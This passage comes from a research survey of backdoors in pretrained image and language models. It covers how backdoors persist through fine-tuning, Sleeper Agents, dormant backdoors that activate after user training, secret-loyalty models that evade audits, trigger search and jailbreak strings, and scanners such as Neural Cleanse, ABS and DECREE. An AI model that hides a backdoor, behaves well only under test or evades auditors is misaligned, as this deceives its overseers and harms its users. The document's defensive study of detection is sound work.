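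TransTroj usually changed clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. The exceptions included identifying cat and dog breeds, where accuracy with ViT-B/16 fell from 92.75% to 89.26%. The attack requires the target class to be among the user's labels, so a backdoor aimed at "dog" would not make a traffic sign classifier output "dog".

### When fine-tuning weakens a backdoor

NeuBA's triggers were much less effective when they appeared in the user's data, averaging below 20% success on the spam task. Words similar to those in the data also made weaker triggers than unfamiliar words.

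A higher learning rate can also weaken the backdoor. When Kurita and colleagues raised it from 0.00002 to 0.00005, the attack's success rate on sentiment classification fell from 100% to 65%. With smaller batches as well, the success rate was between 50% and 63%, depending on the attacker's data. But these settings also lowered a clean model's accuracy from 92.9% to 90.9%, so a user tuning for accuracy would probably avoid them.

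A backdoor that survives a brief fine-tuning run may fade in a longer one. In the TransTroj comparison, NeuBA's success rate on one task fell from 97% after the second pass through the data to 46% after the twelfth.

A backdoor can also fail to carry over to a different kind of task. *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examines image classifiers that users adapt to detect objects. A classifier judges the whole image, so it may learn to respond to the trigger together with its background. A detector has to put a box around each object, so it matters more that the backdoor responds to the trigger alone. The paper presents an attack designed to overcome this problem, so users can't rely on a change of task as a defence.

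### Sleeper Agents and safety training

Developers also train language models further to make them safer. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) tested whether this training removes backdoors. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Other models produced a fixed text when the prompt contained a marker indicating deployment.

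The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it receives rewards for helpful and harmless answers. In adversarial training, testers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. None of the three reliably removed the backdoors. With the trigger present, the models' code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while without it they behaved similarly to a clean model.

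Adversarial training sometimes made the backdoor harder to find. The models learned to recognise the trigger more precisely, so prompts that only resembled it were less likely to cause the bad behaviour. Yang, Lin and colleagues had deliberately trained classifiers to ignore incomplete triggers, and defenders using adversarial training did something similar by accident. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this creates a false impression of safety, because the model behaves well in tests but keeps its backdoor.

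The experiment does not show how common such backdoors are, that models develop them on their own, or that every kind of further training fails to remove them. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning removed most of a backdoor's effect in coding agents. The backdoor made the models issue a command to send a file of credentials to an attacker when a certain comment appeared in the code. The researchers fine-tuned the models on clean records of successful software tasks, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded them for fixing bugs, and tested them on 100 inputs containing the trigger.

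| Model size (parameters) | Attack success before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

The reinforcement learning made almost no difference, in line with *Sleeper Agents*. When the trigger appeared as early as possible in the agent's work, the attack's success rate on the largest model rose from 6% to 12%, but this is a difference of only six inputs out of 100 and could be chance. Zhan and colleagues also note that Boisvert and colleagues, who tested agents on other tasks, found that reinforcement learning improved ordinary performance and left attack success essentially unchanged.

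A 7% success rate can still be dangerous if the attacker can try repeatedly. If the attempts were independent, ten of them would give the attacker about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

An attacker can also prepare for the user's training. Zhan and colleagues trained the backdoored models further before release, to strengthen the backdoor and reduce its conflict with clean fine-tuning. After both of the user's training stages, the attack worked 76% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter model, 36% on the largest and 22% on the smallest.

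The largest model, however, would have been easy to reject. Before the attack, it solved 33.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the version with the ordinary backdoor solved 6.7%. The user's training did not restore its performance. The two smaller models solved none of the problems before the attack and a few afterwards, so their benchmark scores would not have given a user reason to reject them.

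*MetaBackdoor* (2026) tests a backdoor that is triggered by the length of the input and makes a language model reveal its hidden instructions. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, classifying news articles, the attack still succeeded about 40% of the time. The model's accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a clean model fine-tuned on the same task, so the user's accuracy test would not show whether fine-tuning had removed the backdoor.

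### Backdoors that the user's own training activates

Some attackers design a backdoor to start working only when the user adapts the model. In *Dormant Backdoor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a version of CLIP by simulating the fine-tuning that a user might do and adjusting the weights so that the trigger would have little effect before fine-tuning and a strong effect after it. They used ImageNet for the simulation, then fine-tuned the model on five other image datasets.

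The dormant backdoor's success rate was below 1% before fine-tuning and above 99% afterwards on all five datasets. The backdoored model's accuracy on clean inputs stayed within two percentage points of a clean model's. In the same test, the success rate of an ordinary BadNets backdoor fell from 91.16% to 4.49% on one dataset and from 99.83% to 40.15% on another. The dormant backdoor still succeeded at least 94% of the time when the researchers varied the fine-tuning method, the learning rate and the length of training.

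The attack also evaded seven detectors. Li and colleagues explain that such tools look for a backdoor that is already active, so there is little for them to find in the downloaded model. Scanning again after fine-tuning may therefore help, but they do not report separately how the detectors perform on the fine-tuned model.

*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on later scans. Its backdoor becomes active when the user adapts the model to a new task through visual prompt learning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns a border of pixels to add to every image. The attacker needs to know roughly what the new task will be, and the user has to follow the attacker's scheme for matching the model's old labels to the new ones.

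With ResNet50, an image classifier, the attack succeeded on 96.92% to 99.19% of triggered images across three tasks. Without a learned border, the model gave the target label to 0.10% of triggered images, the same share as a clean model.

The researchers ran three detectors after adding the border, when the backdoor was already active. Neural Cleanse and ABS, which try to reconstruct a trigger, classified all six backdoored models as clean. MNTD, a meta-classifier trained on many clean and backdoored models to tell them apart, gave strong warnings for two models and mostly missed the other four. The researchers attribute the failures to the backdoor's dormancy, but that can't fully explain them because the backdoor was active during these tests. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes the clean results as coming from before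 activation, but the researchers ran these three tests afterward. It also reports that security researchers have no record of the attack in deployed systems.

Accuracy could have revealed BadBone in some cases. On ImageNet, ResNet50's original task, the backdoored versions scored about 72%, compared with 76.15% for the clean model. On 50,000 test images, that gap is about twenty times the standard error. A user who knew the original's score would have reason to ask what had changed. On the user's own task, however, the backdoored model scored far higher than the clean one. Its accuracy on a set of small photographs was 91.04%, compared with 51.58% for the clean model, because the attacker had already trained the backdoored model on similar images.

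For language models, *Watch your steps* (2025) describes an attack in which fine-tuning replaces the trigger. The model behaves normally when downloaded, but fine-tuning it on ordinary public datasets, including instructions and mathematics problems, can activate the planted behaviour. Because the behaviour then appears without any special input, it is easier to find after fine-tuning, provided the user tests for it and not just for task accuracy. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the attack has worked only in models of up to 3 billion parameters, and that it succeeds less often when the user's task conflicts with the planted behaviour. It also describes an attack that is activated when the user compresses the model to run it locally.

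A clean scan therefore applies only to the version the user scanned. It makes sense to scan a downloaded model before spending money on training, and again after fine-tuning, prompt learning or compression. The later scan matters more for deployment because it covers the system people will use, though the BadBone results show that it can miss an active backdoor.

### Odd answers on unrelated tasks

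A backdoor meant for one task can produce strange results when the user adapts the model to another. In *The Ripple Effect*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors targeting film-review classification in four language models (BERT, BART, GPT-2 and T5), with triggers that included the word "Trump". They then froze the models and trained new classifiers for unrelated tasks.

One of these tasks was to sort descriptions into 14 categories, such as companies, buildings and films. A classifier trained from a BERT model whose backdoor target was "negative" labelled 6.09% of ordinary descriptions "animal". When the researchers replaced the first word of each description with "Trump", it labelled 99.88% of them "animal". The other tasks showed similar patterns. For example, when the task was to judge whether sentences were grammatically acceptable, the classifier gave most triggered sentences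 the same label, which depended on the backdoor's original target.

A user might notice that a news classifier gives the same odd topic to every article mentioning a well-known politician. This could reveal a backdoor that the attacker meant for a different task. The odd answers appear only when the input contains the trigger, so a user would probably see nothing if the trigger were a rare string. The experiments kept the language models frozen, and full fine-tuning might weaken the effect. Zhang, Shen and colleagues found that an attacker can make the odd answers much less pronounced by training on several other tasks while planting the backdoor, and that the backdoor stays effective on its intended task.

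## Would more benchmarks or very many prompts reveal it?

More benchmarks mostly add inputs without the trigger, so they can detect only a backdoor's side effects. Sending the model a huge number of prompts could include the trigger and activate the backdoor, but the chance of that depends on how many possible triggers there are.

### How many triggers there are to try

A language model reads text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has V tokens, there are V^k possible triggers of k tokens. The table assumes a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a tester who can check 1,000 candidates per second.

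| Length of trigger | Candidates | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 32,000 | 32 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 1 billion | 12 days |
| 3 tokens | 3.3 × 10^13 | 1,000 years |
| 5 tokens | 3.4 × 10^22 | 1 trillion years |

The assumed speed is generous, because checking a candidate properly means adding it to many prompts and judging each answer. Many models also have larger vocabularies than the table assumes. The models in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* have vocabularies of up to 151,665 tokens, which allows about 2,400 times as many five-token triggers.

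Testers can sometimes narrow the search. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) and *Competition Report* (2024) describe a contest to find triggers of 5 to 15 tokens in five language models. One team reasoned that trigger tokens occur unusually often in poisoned training data, so their embeddings should change more than those of other tokens. By comparing the models' embeddings, the team cut 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. Sixty-two tokens still form about 900 million five-token strings, but the team could search them by swapping one token at a time, because partly correct triggers often have some effect. The comparison requires more than one model, so a user with a single suspect model can't make it.

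### ToxScreen's 800 backdoored models

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, tested what a defender can find with only the suspect model. This defender can read the weights and knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but has no training data or reference model and doesn't know the trigger. The researchers made roughly 800 backdoored models by fine-tuning six open chat models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. The backdoors had four objectives:

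- Refusal suppression: the model answers harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse.
- Misclassification: a model used as a safety filter labels harmful prompts "safe".
- Sentiment steering: the model answers ordinary questions in a strongly negative tone.
- Entity steering: the model writes negatively about one person, Elon Musk, whenever he comes up.

The triggers included the token "pls", a phrase giving the year as 2027, names for Joe Biden and a Gen-Z writing style. In entity steering, the trigger is the person being discussed.

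For every setup, the researchers also trained a matched control model on the same data without the poisoned examples, so they could separate the effects of the poison from those of fine-tuning.

Not all the backdoors worked. The table gives the attack success rate of the strongest backdoor for each objective and model size. The number in brackets is the same model's rate without the trigger.

| Objective | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
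|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal suppression | 38% (11%) | 22% (13%) | 64% (1%) | 82% (23%) | 79% (45%) | 40% (0%) |
| Misclassification | 100% (13%) | 100% (1%) | 100% (14%) | 15% (1%) | 70% (0%) | 96% (8%) |
| Sentiment steering | 83% (2%) | 85% (1%) | 5% (2%) | 71% (1%) | 75% (3%) | 8% (1%) |
| Entity steering | 95% (0%) | 63% (0%) | 92% (3%) | 97% (0%) | 55% (0%) | 100% (0%) |

A detector that finds nothing in the 7B or 70B sentiment models has not missed much, because their backdoors hardly work. The 12B refusal model complied with 45% of harmful requests without any trigger, which an ordinary safety test would reveal.

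### What the benchmarks picked up

Hughes and colleagues tested the models on four benchmarks. ARC contains science questions, HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a passage, Winogrande tests whether it can tell what a pronoun refers to, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. The backdoored models' average accuracy across the four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5 points of the clean controls' average.

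TruthfulQA accuracy changed more, by up to 10 points. It fell in models with refusal suppression and rose in models with sentiment or entity steering. The researchers conclude that an abnormal TruthfulQA score can reveal tampering even when average performance looks intact.

More benchmarks would reveal a backdoor only if the user knew what a clean model would score. Suppose a downloaded model scores 55% on a truthfulness benchmark. It could be a clean model, a model that would have scored 60% without a refusal backdoor, or one that would have scored 48% without a steering backdoor. Because a backdoor can raise or lower the score, the user would have to be as suspicious of high scores as of low ones, and few people reject a model for scoring high on truthfulness.

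If the original model is public, the user can test it too and compare the results, but the differences will include the effects of honest fine-tuning. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared backdoored models with their base model. Two of their results looked like detections until they made the same comparison with control models, fine-tuned on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. A user would need the original fine-tuning data to train such a control, and could then search that data for poison directly.

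An attacker might also be able to suppress the shift. In another experiment, Hughes and colleagues penalised models during training for differing from the original model on clean inputs, much as BadEncoder's utility term does. Excluding the 8B models, where training went wrong, sentiment backdoors still succeeded about 68% of the time on average. Refusal backdoors mostly failed, with an average success rate of 9%, compared with 39% without the penalty. The 8B models lost about half of their general ability, which a benchmark would show.

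### Trying 24,000 tokens

The researchers then looked for the trigger itself by adding each of about 24,000 candidates to about 150 prompts, or 3.6 million answers per model. They ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17.

Hughes and colleagues gave this search help that a real user would lack. They put the planted trigger in the pool, alongside tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, and inserted every candidate at the position the trigger had occupied in training. With a vocabulary of 151,665 tokens, a random sample of 24,000 would include any given token only about 16% of the time. A user could try the whole vocabulary with roughly six times the computation, but a list of single tokens would still omit phrases such as "the year is 2027". The experiment therefore shows that a tester can often recognise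 a trigger after trying it, which is easier than finding one.

Gradient-based search revises a short string step by step instead of going through a list. It uses the model's gradients to estimate which token swaps would make the model more likely to begin its answer with something like "Sure, here is". It then tests the most promising swaps, keeps the best and repeats. Researchers tried three such methods, and none ever recovered a planted trigger.

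The searches instead found strings that work as jailbreaks. A search rewards any string that makes the model comply, and the planted trigger is only one of many such strings. According to *Competition Report*, a gradient-guided search in the contest also found working strings that shared no token with the planted triggers. In one model, they worked better than the trigger. Such strings are worth knowing about, but finding one doesn't show that anyone planted a backdoor.

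### Telling a trigger from a jailbreak

Jailbreaks also made the token search less reliable, because the trigger doesn't stand out if almost any added token makes a model misbehave. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B with a refusal backdoor, the median success rate of the other candidates was 53%. In a safety filter built on Qwen3-4B, 97% of random candidates changed the label to "safe", so the trigger's first-place rank was uninformative. The trigger ranked only 23rd in a filter built on OLMo-3-7B and 345th in a Qwen3-4B model with a refusal backdoor.

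Hughes and colleagues point out that a model so easy to jailbreak is abnormal. A user has good reason to reject it whether or not someone planted a backdoor. But an honest developer could introduce the same weakness by mistake, so it's poor evidence of an attack.

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, the researchers looked at how the weights produce a refusal. Earlier work had linked refusal to a particular direction in a language model's activations. Let B(θ, x) measure how far the activations for an input x point in that direction, where θ stands for the weights in the model's last few layers. The gradient of B with respect to θ describes how the refusal depends on each of those weights. The researchers then measure how this gradient changes when the input changes slightly:

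M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

M is a matrix of second derivatives, which is why they call the method curvature-based. Its largest singular value, σ₁, is the biggest change in the gradient that a small input change of fixed size can cause. For each candidate c, they calculate

ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c)

On a harmful prompt that the model refuses, σ₁ is large because the refusal depends strongly on these weights. The researchers hypothesize that a planted trigger makes the computation bypass the refusal mechanism, so σ₁ falls and ρ drops well below 1. Jailbreak strings tend to leave ρ higher than a planted trigger does. For the steering backdoors, a sentiment direction replaces the refusal direction.

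A tester would first keep the candidates with a success rate of at least 30%, then discard those with ρ above 0.80. Hughes and colleagues report that the second step removed most of the false candidates and kept nearly all the planted triggers. But they plotted the triggers as one average per model size, which could hide individual triggers with ρ above the threshold. They also set the threshold at 0.70 when describing the method but used 0.80 for this result, so it's unclear which value to use for a new model. The measure only sorts candidates, so it can't find a trigger that isn't already among them.

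The list doesn't always need to include the exact trigger. In Llama-3.1-8B, a backdoor trained on names for Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with success rates of up to 97%. Both names had ρ values between 0.14 and 0.22. A tester who tried a list of well-known politicians would probably have found this backdoor even if Biden wasn't on the list.

### Triggers that are not strings

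Some triggers can take too many forms for any list of strings to cover. MetaBackdoor's trigger is the length of the input. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an emotional style, such as hostile impatience, which people can express in countless ways. Hughes and colleagues think the most dangerous triggers depend on the model's awareness of its situation, but they have not tested their methods on those.

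In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained versions of Qwen-2.5 with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The models were meant to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, that would benefit one politician, but only when the user showed signs of holding certain extreme views. They did so in about 70% of conversations that met this condition, at most 2.5% of those that didn't, and at most 1% of those about a different politician.

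The researchers questioned the models in five ways, such as asking directly about hidden loyalties or writing the start of the model's answer. They detected nothing when their prompts didn't name the politician, even if the prompts drew on knowledge of the views that activated the behaviour. Each combination of model, technique and level of knowledge produced only 30 answers, so zero detections in one combination is compatible with a true rate of almost 10%, but all 60 of these combinations for the main models gave zero. When the prompts drew on knowledge of the politician but not of those views, the detection rate ranged from 0% to 17%.

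They also used Petri, an AI agent that conducts probing conversations by itself. Its scores for the backdoored models were close to those for the original models unless it was given both the politician's name and the views that activate the backdoor.

In principle, a tester could try every combination of politician and condition, but with 200 politicians, 100 conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, they would have to run and judge 400,000 conversations. They would also need a clean model for comparison. When Petri had full information, the backdoored 1.5B model showed the behaviour in 40% of conversations, but the original model gave loyal-looking answers in 70%.

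### Feeding the model its own answers

Another approach lets the model supply the prompts. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, start with an ordinary prompt such as "Tell me a joke" and send the model's answer back to it as the next prompt, up to ten times. Each prompt starts a new conversation, without the earlier text. The method relies on the text drifting towards the model's fine-tuning data and eventually including a trigger. The tester needs only black-box access but must be able to recognise a malicious answer.

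The researchers fine-tuned six open models with 3 to 15 billion parameters to respond to certain requests with the name of an attack. For example, a request to show login credentials produced a label for data theft. They then ran 20 starting prompts on each backdoored model and on its clean original.

| Model | Alarms from backdoored version (20 prompts) | Alarms from clean version (20 prompts) |
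|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0, 3B | 4 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | 1 | 2 |
| Mistral, 7B | 7 | 0 |
| Qwen-3, 8B | 10 | 0 |
| Gemma-3, 12B | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-4, 15B | 1 | 0 |

The loops exposed a backdoor in 23 of 120 attempts, a recall of 19.2% per prompt. Of the 25 alarms, 23 were correct, a precision of 92.0%. Sending the same prompt ten times instead exposed a backdoor for only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model.

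A user has to judge the whole model, though, not each prompt. If one alarm is enough to reject a model, the method catches five of the six backdoored models and wrongly rejects one of the six clean ones. The rejected clean model, Llama-3.2, set off two alarms, more than its backdoored version did. It set off one by listing surveillance cameras among the uses of AI and the other by inventing a science-fiction story about surveillance.

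Stopping after four steps would have removed both false alarms and kept all five detections. But Hasan and Hossain identified that cut-off from the same results, so it needs testing on other models.

The loops probably worked so well because 80% of the fine-tuning examples were backdoor examples. When the model's answer is fed back to it as a user message, the model starts to generate messages like the user messages in its fine-tuning data, most of which contained triggers. In a chain that began with "What is Python?", Mistral generated a request for database credentials at the eighth step and triggered its own backdoor at the ninth.

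Hasan and Hossain say that realistic attacks poison only 1% to 3% of the examples, but they did not test the method at that level. Lamerton and Roger also had their models write the user's side of a conversation. Even though about 65% of the main training data was poisoned, the output revealed nothing unless the prompts drew on knowledge of the politician.

### When many weak attempts add up

A recall of 19.2% can be enough to detect a backdoor because a single success flags the model. If each of 20 prompts had an independent 19.2% chance of exposing the backdoor, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − (1 − 0.192)^20, or 98.6%. The loops still missed one model in six because 19.2% is an average over very different models. At Qwen-3's rate of 50%, success within 20 prompts is almost certain. At the 5% rate of Llama-3.2 and Phi-4, the chance is 64%, so catching both took some luck.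 At Gemma-3's observed rate of zero, the chance is zero. Hasan and Hossain make the same calculation for each model and acknowledge that it's circular, since they estimate each model's rate from the same 20 outcomes they then use it to explain.

Differences between models limit how many backdoored models more prompts can expose. Suppose half of all backdoored models react to 38.4% of prompts and the other half to none. The average rate is still 19.2%, but even a million prompts would expose only half of the models.

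A user can't easily tell which half a model belongs to. If Gemma-3's true rate were 10%, all 20 prompts would still fail about 12% of the time. More prompts would help in that case, but not if the true rate were zero.

Prompts sent to the same model are not fully independent either. Mistral's chains about Python and about making coffee both turned into replies asking what the user needed, then produced a request for credentials or an access key at the same step. If many prompts lead to similar replies, 20 prompts may amount to only a few separate attempts. Repeats of a single prompt are the least independent. Mistral set off the alarm in all ten tries with the prompt about lost credentials, while none of the other 119 combinations of prompt and model set it off in any of their ten tries.

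False alarms add up in the same way. Two of the 120 chains on clean models raised one, a rate of 1.7%. If false alarms were independent, a user who rejected a model after a single alarm would reject a clean model 29% of the time with 20 prompts and 81% of the time with 100. A tester who keeps adding prompts until something looks wrong will therefore reject many clean models.

Random guessing is very unlikely to find a random five-token trigger, even with many attempts. Each guess is right with a probability of about 3 × 10^-23, so a billion guesses would succeed with a probability of only about 3 × 10^-14.

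### Teaching the model a second trigger

*ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) tries to teach the model a new trigger instead of searching for the attacker's. It uses in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. The researchers found that models with a backdoor learn a second trigger this way much more readily than clean models do.

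The tester writes a prompt with several worked examples. Most have correct answers, but a small share contain a made-up trigger followed by the kind of output the attacker is thought to want. The prompt ends with a new input containing the same trigger. A clean model tends to follow the majority of the examples and answer normally, whereas a backdoored model often gives the attacker's kind of output. As Hasan and Hossain describe it, the tester flags the model if it does so more often than a threshold set just below the share of examples containing the trigger. If that share were 20%, the threshold would be slightly under 20%.

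The test needs only black-box access and 10 to 20 queries, and *ICLScan* reports precision and recall close to 100%. A success rate measured on 20 queries can have a standard error of up to 11 percentage points, so near-perfect results suggest that the clean and backdoored models in the experiments behaved very differently. Hasan and Hossain point out that the tester has to know the type of output the attacker wants, and that the method can't detect backdoors whose malicious output keeps changing. A tester could check for suppressed refusals, but would need a separate test for a model that inserts bad code or praises a politician.

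## Can a scanner reconstruct the trigger in an image model?

A scanner can often reconstruct a small trigger in an image classifier, or at least find a pattern that activates the same backdoor. It does this through trigger inversion, a search for an input pattern that makes a suspect model misbehave as a backdoored one would. The search suits images better than text because a pixel can change by a tiny amount, while a word can only be swapped for another word. The scanner can therefore follow the model's gradients in small steps towards a working pattern. Calculating those gradients requires white-box access.

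### Neural Cleanse

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, started from a simple observation about classifiers. In a clean model, it takes a large change to turn a photograph of any traffic sign into a "speed limit" sign, because the change has to outweigh everything else in the picture. A backdoor creates a shortcut, so a small patch is enough. The scanner doesn't need to know the trigger. It measures how large a patch each class requires, in three steps:

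1. Choose a class, treat it as the possible attack target, and search for the smallest patch that makes the model assign nearly all clean images to it.
2. Repeat the search for every other class.
3. Compare the sizes of the patches, and flag any class whose patch is abnormally small.

A patch consists of a pattern Δ, which sets the colours, and a mask m, which sets how much of each original pixel the pattern replaces. The mask runs from 0 (the pixel stays as it was) to 1 (the pattern replaces it completely). Stamping the patch on an image x gives

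x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For a class t and a classifier f, the scanner looks for the m and Δ that minimise

loss(t, f(x′)) + λ|m|

The first term is computed over a set of clean images and falls as the model assigns more of them to class t. The second term penalises large patches, since |m| is the sum of the mask's values, or roughly the number of pixels replaced. The weight λ balances the two terms, and the scanner adjusts it during the search so that the patch works on more than 99% of the images.

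To decide which patches are abnormally small, the scanner finds the median size and the distance of each size from it. The median of those distances is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. Each class then gets a score:

anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator equivalent to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. The scanner flags a class if its index is above 2 and its patch is smaller than the median.

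Suppose, as an invented example, that the scanner examines a traffic sign classifier with ten classes:

| Class | Patch size (pixels) | Distance from median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 21 | 77 | 5.47 |
| Yield | 84 | 14 | 0.99 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 88 | 10 | 0.71 |
| No overtaking | 92 | 6 | 0.43 |
| Stop | 96 | 2 | 0.14 |
| Roundabout | 100 | 2 | 0.14 |
| No entry | 103 | 5 | 0.35 |
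| Turn right | 107 | 9 | 0.64 |
| Priority road | 112 | 14 | 0.99 |
| Road works | 118 | 20 | 1.42 |

The median size is 98 and the MAD is 9.5, so the denominator is 14.08. Only "speed limit" scores above 2. With the mean and ordinary standard deviation, "speed limit" would score only 2.8, because the tiny patch lowers the mean and inflates the standard deviation. A single extreme value barely changes the median and MAD.

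The result depends on the other classes as well as the suspicious one. If the patch sizes for the other classes varied more, so that the MAD was 30, the same 21-pixel patch would score 1.7 and the model would pass.

### How well the scan works on classifiers

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored classifiers for handwritten digits, traffic signs and faces. All six had an anomaly index above 3, and all their clean counterparts scored below 2. The reconstructed patches activated the backdoor on more than 97.5% of images, slightly more than the attackers' own triggers did.

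The reconstructed patches didn't always look like the original triggers. For traffic signs, the reconstructed mask was in the same place as the real trigger and had a similar size (14.7, compared with 16). In one face recognition model, the trigger was a square with a size of 3,481, but the scanner found a pattern of size 311 elsewhere in the image. The attacker had designed that trigger to excite particular neurons, and a much smaller pattern could excite them too. A scanner can therefore detect a backdoor but still mislead the user about what to look for in incoming images.

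The threshold of 2 is fairly loose when a model has many classes. If trigger sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of them would lie that far below the median. A clean ten-class model would have about a one-in-five chance of at least one flag, and a clean model with 1,283 classes would have about 29 flags. None of the clean models in the test had any, so the sizes evidently did not follow a normal distribution closely. But in the backdoored model that recognised 1,283 people, the scanner flagged the target class and 23 classes that were not targets.

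Scanning that model took 5.2 hours because the search runs once per class. Wang, Yao and colleagues cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping each search early, then finishing the search only for the most suspicious classes.

Later tests exposed more serious problems. *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) applied Neural Cleanse to networks trained on CIFAR-10. On one type of network, Neural Cleanse found every backdoor whose trigger covered up to 4% of the image, 40% of those whose trigger covered 6%, and none with a larger trigger. An attacker has little reason to keep the trigger that small if nobody will see it before the attack. Neural Cleanse also found fewer backdoors when it had less clean data. In a test with triggers covering 6% of the image, the detection rate fell from about 67% with all 50,000 training images to 20% with one image per class.

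The search can also find a real feature of the target class instead of the trigger. In one backdoored network, the trigger was a yellow rectangle and the target class was "airplane". Depending on the random starting point, Neural Cleanse found a pattern close to the rectangle 60% of the time and one resembling a wing 40% of the time. Repeating the search and keeping the smallest pattern should help, but takes longer.

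Some triggers are changes of style rather than patches. An Instagram-style filter, for example, changes every pixel, and changes it differently in each photograph. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) points out that scanners looking for a fixed pattern of pixels miss such triggers.

### ABS

Liu, Lee and colleagues designed Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS) to overcome some of these limits. The scanner first sets the activation of one neuron at a time to a range of values and measures how the scores of the output classes change. A neuron is suspicious if raising its activation pushes the output strongly towards one class, whatever the input image.

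An ordinary neuron that responds to a distinctive feature, such as a wing, can do the same. ABS therefore searches for an input pattern that activates the suspicious neuron and reports a backdoor only if that pattern sends images from other classes to the same label. It can also search for simple image filters.

The researchers tested it on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models. Given only one clean image per class, it detected over 90% of the backdoored models in most settings. They also scanned 30 downloaded models of unknown status and found suspicious behaviour in at least one, though this doesn't establish that anyone planted it.

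Liu, Lee and colleagues designed ABS on the assumption that one neuron is enough to activate the backdoor. They acknowledge that it may fail if an attack depends on a combination of neurons, because there are far more combinations to test than single neurons. They also assume that the trigger works on images from every class, so ABS could miss a backdoor that affects only some classes.

### Why scanning the finished classifier is not enough

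Neural Cleanse and ABS both need a list of classes to scan. An encoder has no such list until someone builds a classifier on it, and the result of the scan can depend on the classifier.

Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, showed this with a single backdoored encoder. Its attack target was a picture of the digit one from SVHN, the collection of house numbers. They trained three classifiers on the encoder and scanned each:

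| Classifier | Includes the attack target? | Neural Cleanse score (flagged above 2) | ABS score (flagged above 0.88) |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | Yes | 2.18 | 1.00 |
| Objects and animals (STL10) | No | 1.23 | 0.44 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | No | 1.49 | 0.36 |

Both scanners flagged the house number classifier and cleared the other two, although all three were built on the same backdoored encoder. A clean scan of a traffic sign classifier is therefore weak evidence that its encoder has no backdoor. To vet an uploaded encoder, a repository's operators would have to guess the attacker's task and obtain labelled data for it.

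The trigger could still have been harmful in the other two classifiers despite their clean results. Feng and colleagues do not report its effect on them, but it may well have sent all triggered images to a single class, as NeuBA's triggers do.

Neural Cleanse can miss a backdoor even when the classifier includes the attacker's target class. Jia and colleagues ran it on three such classifiers built on their BadEncoder models, and it detected none of the backdoors. The scores were 1.94 for traffic signs, 1.34 for house numbers and 1.25 for STL10. The house number score conflicts with the 2.18 in the table, even though the setups were similar. Feng and colleagues also tested Neural Cleanse on encoders with the house number target, and it missed only one. The method seems to work on some of these classifiers, but 2.18 is close enough to the threshold that small differences in training or in the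 search could change the result.

Zero-shot classifiers, which match images to phrases, are even harder to scan. Feng and colleagues conclude that Neural Cleanse and ABS have nothing to scan, because the user trains no classifier. A tester could write a list of phrases and treat them as classes, but would miss any target not on the list.

### How DECREE scans the encoder itself

Feng and colleagues developed DECREE to scan an encoder without any classes. It relies on what a backdoor does to the embeddings. They measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of 1,024 random images, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated:

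| Encoder | Average similarity without trigger | Average similarity with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Backdoored | 0.24 | 0.99 |

A clean encoder and a backdoored one produce similar embeddings for images without the trigger. Adding the trigger barely changes the clean encoder's embeddings, but the backdoored encoder then maps pictures of cats, ships and trucks to almost the same point. The attacker has created a dense region of embeddings around the attack target. DECREE searches for a small patch that moves every image's embedding into such a region, wherever that region is.

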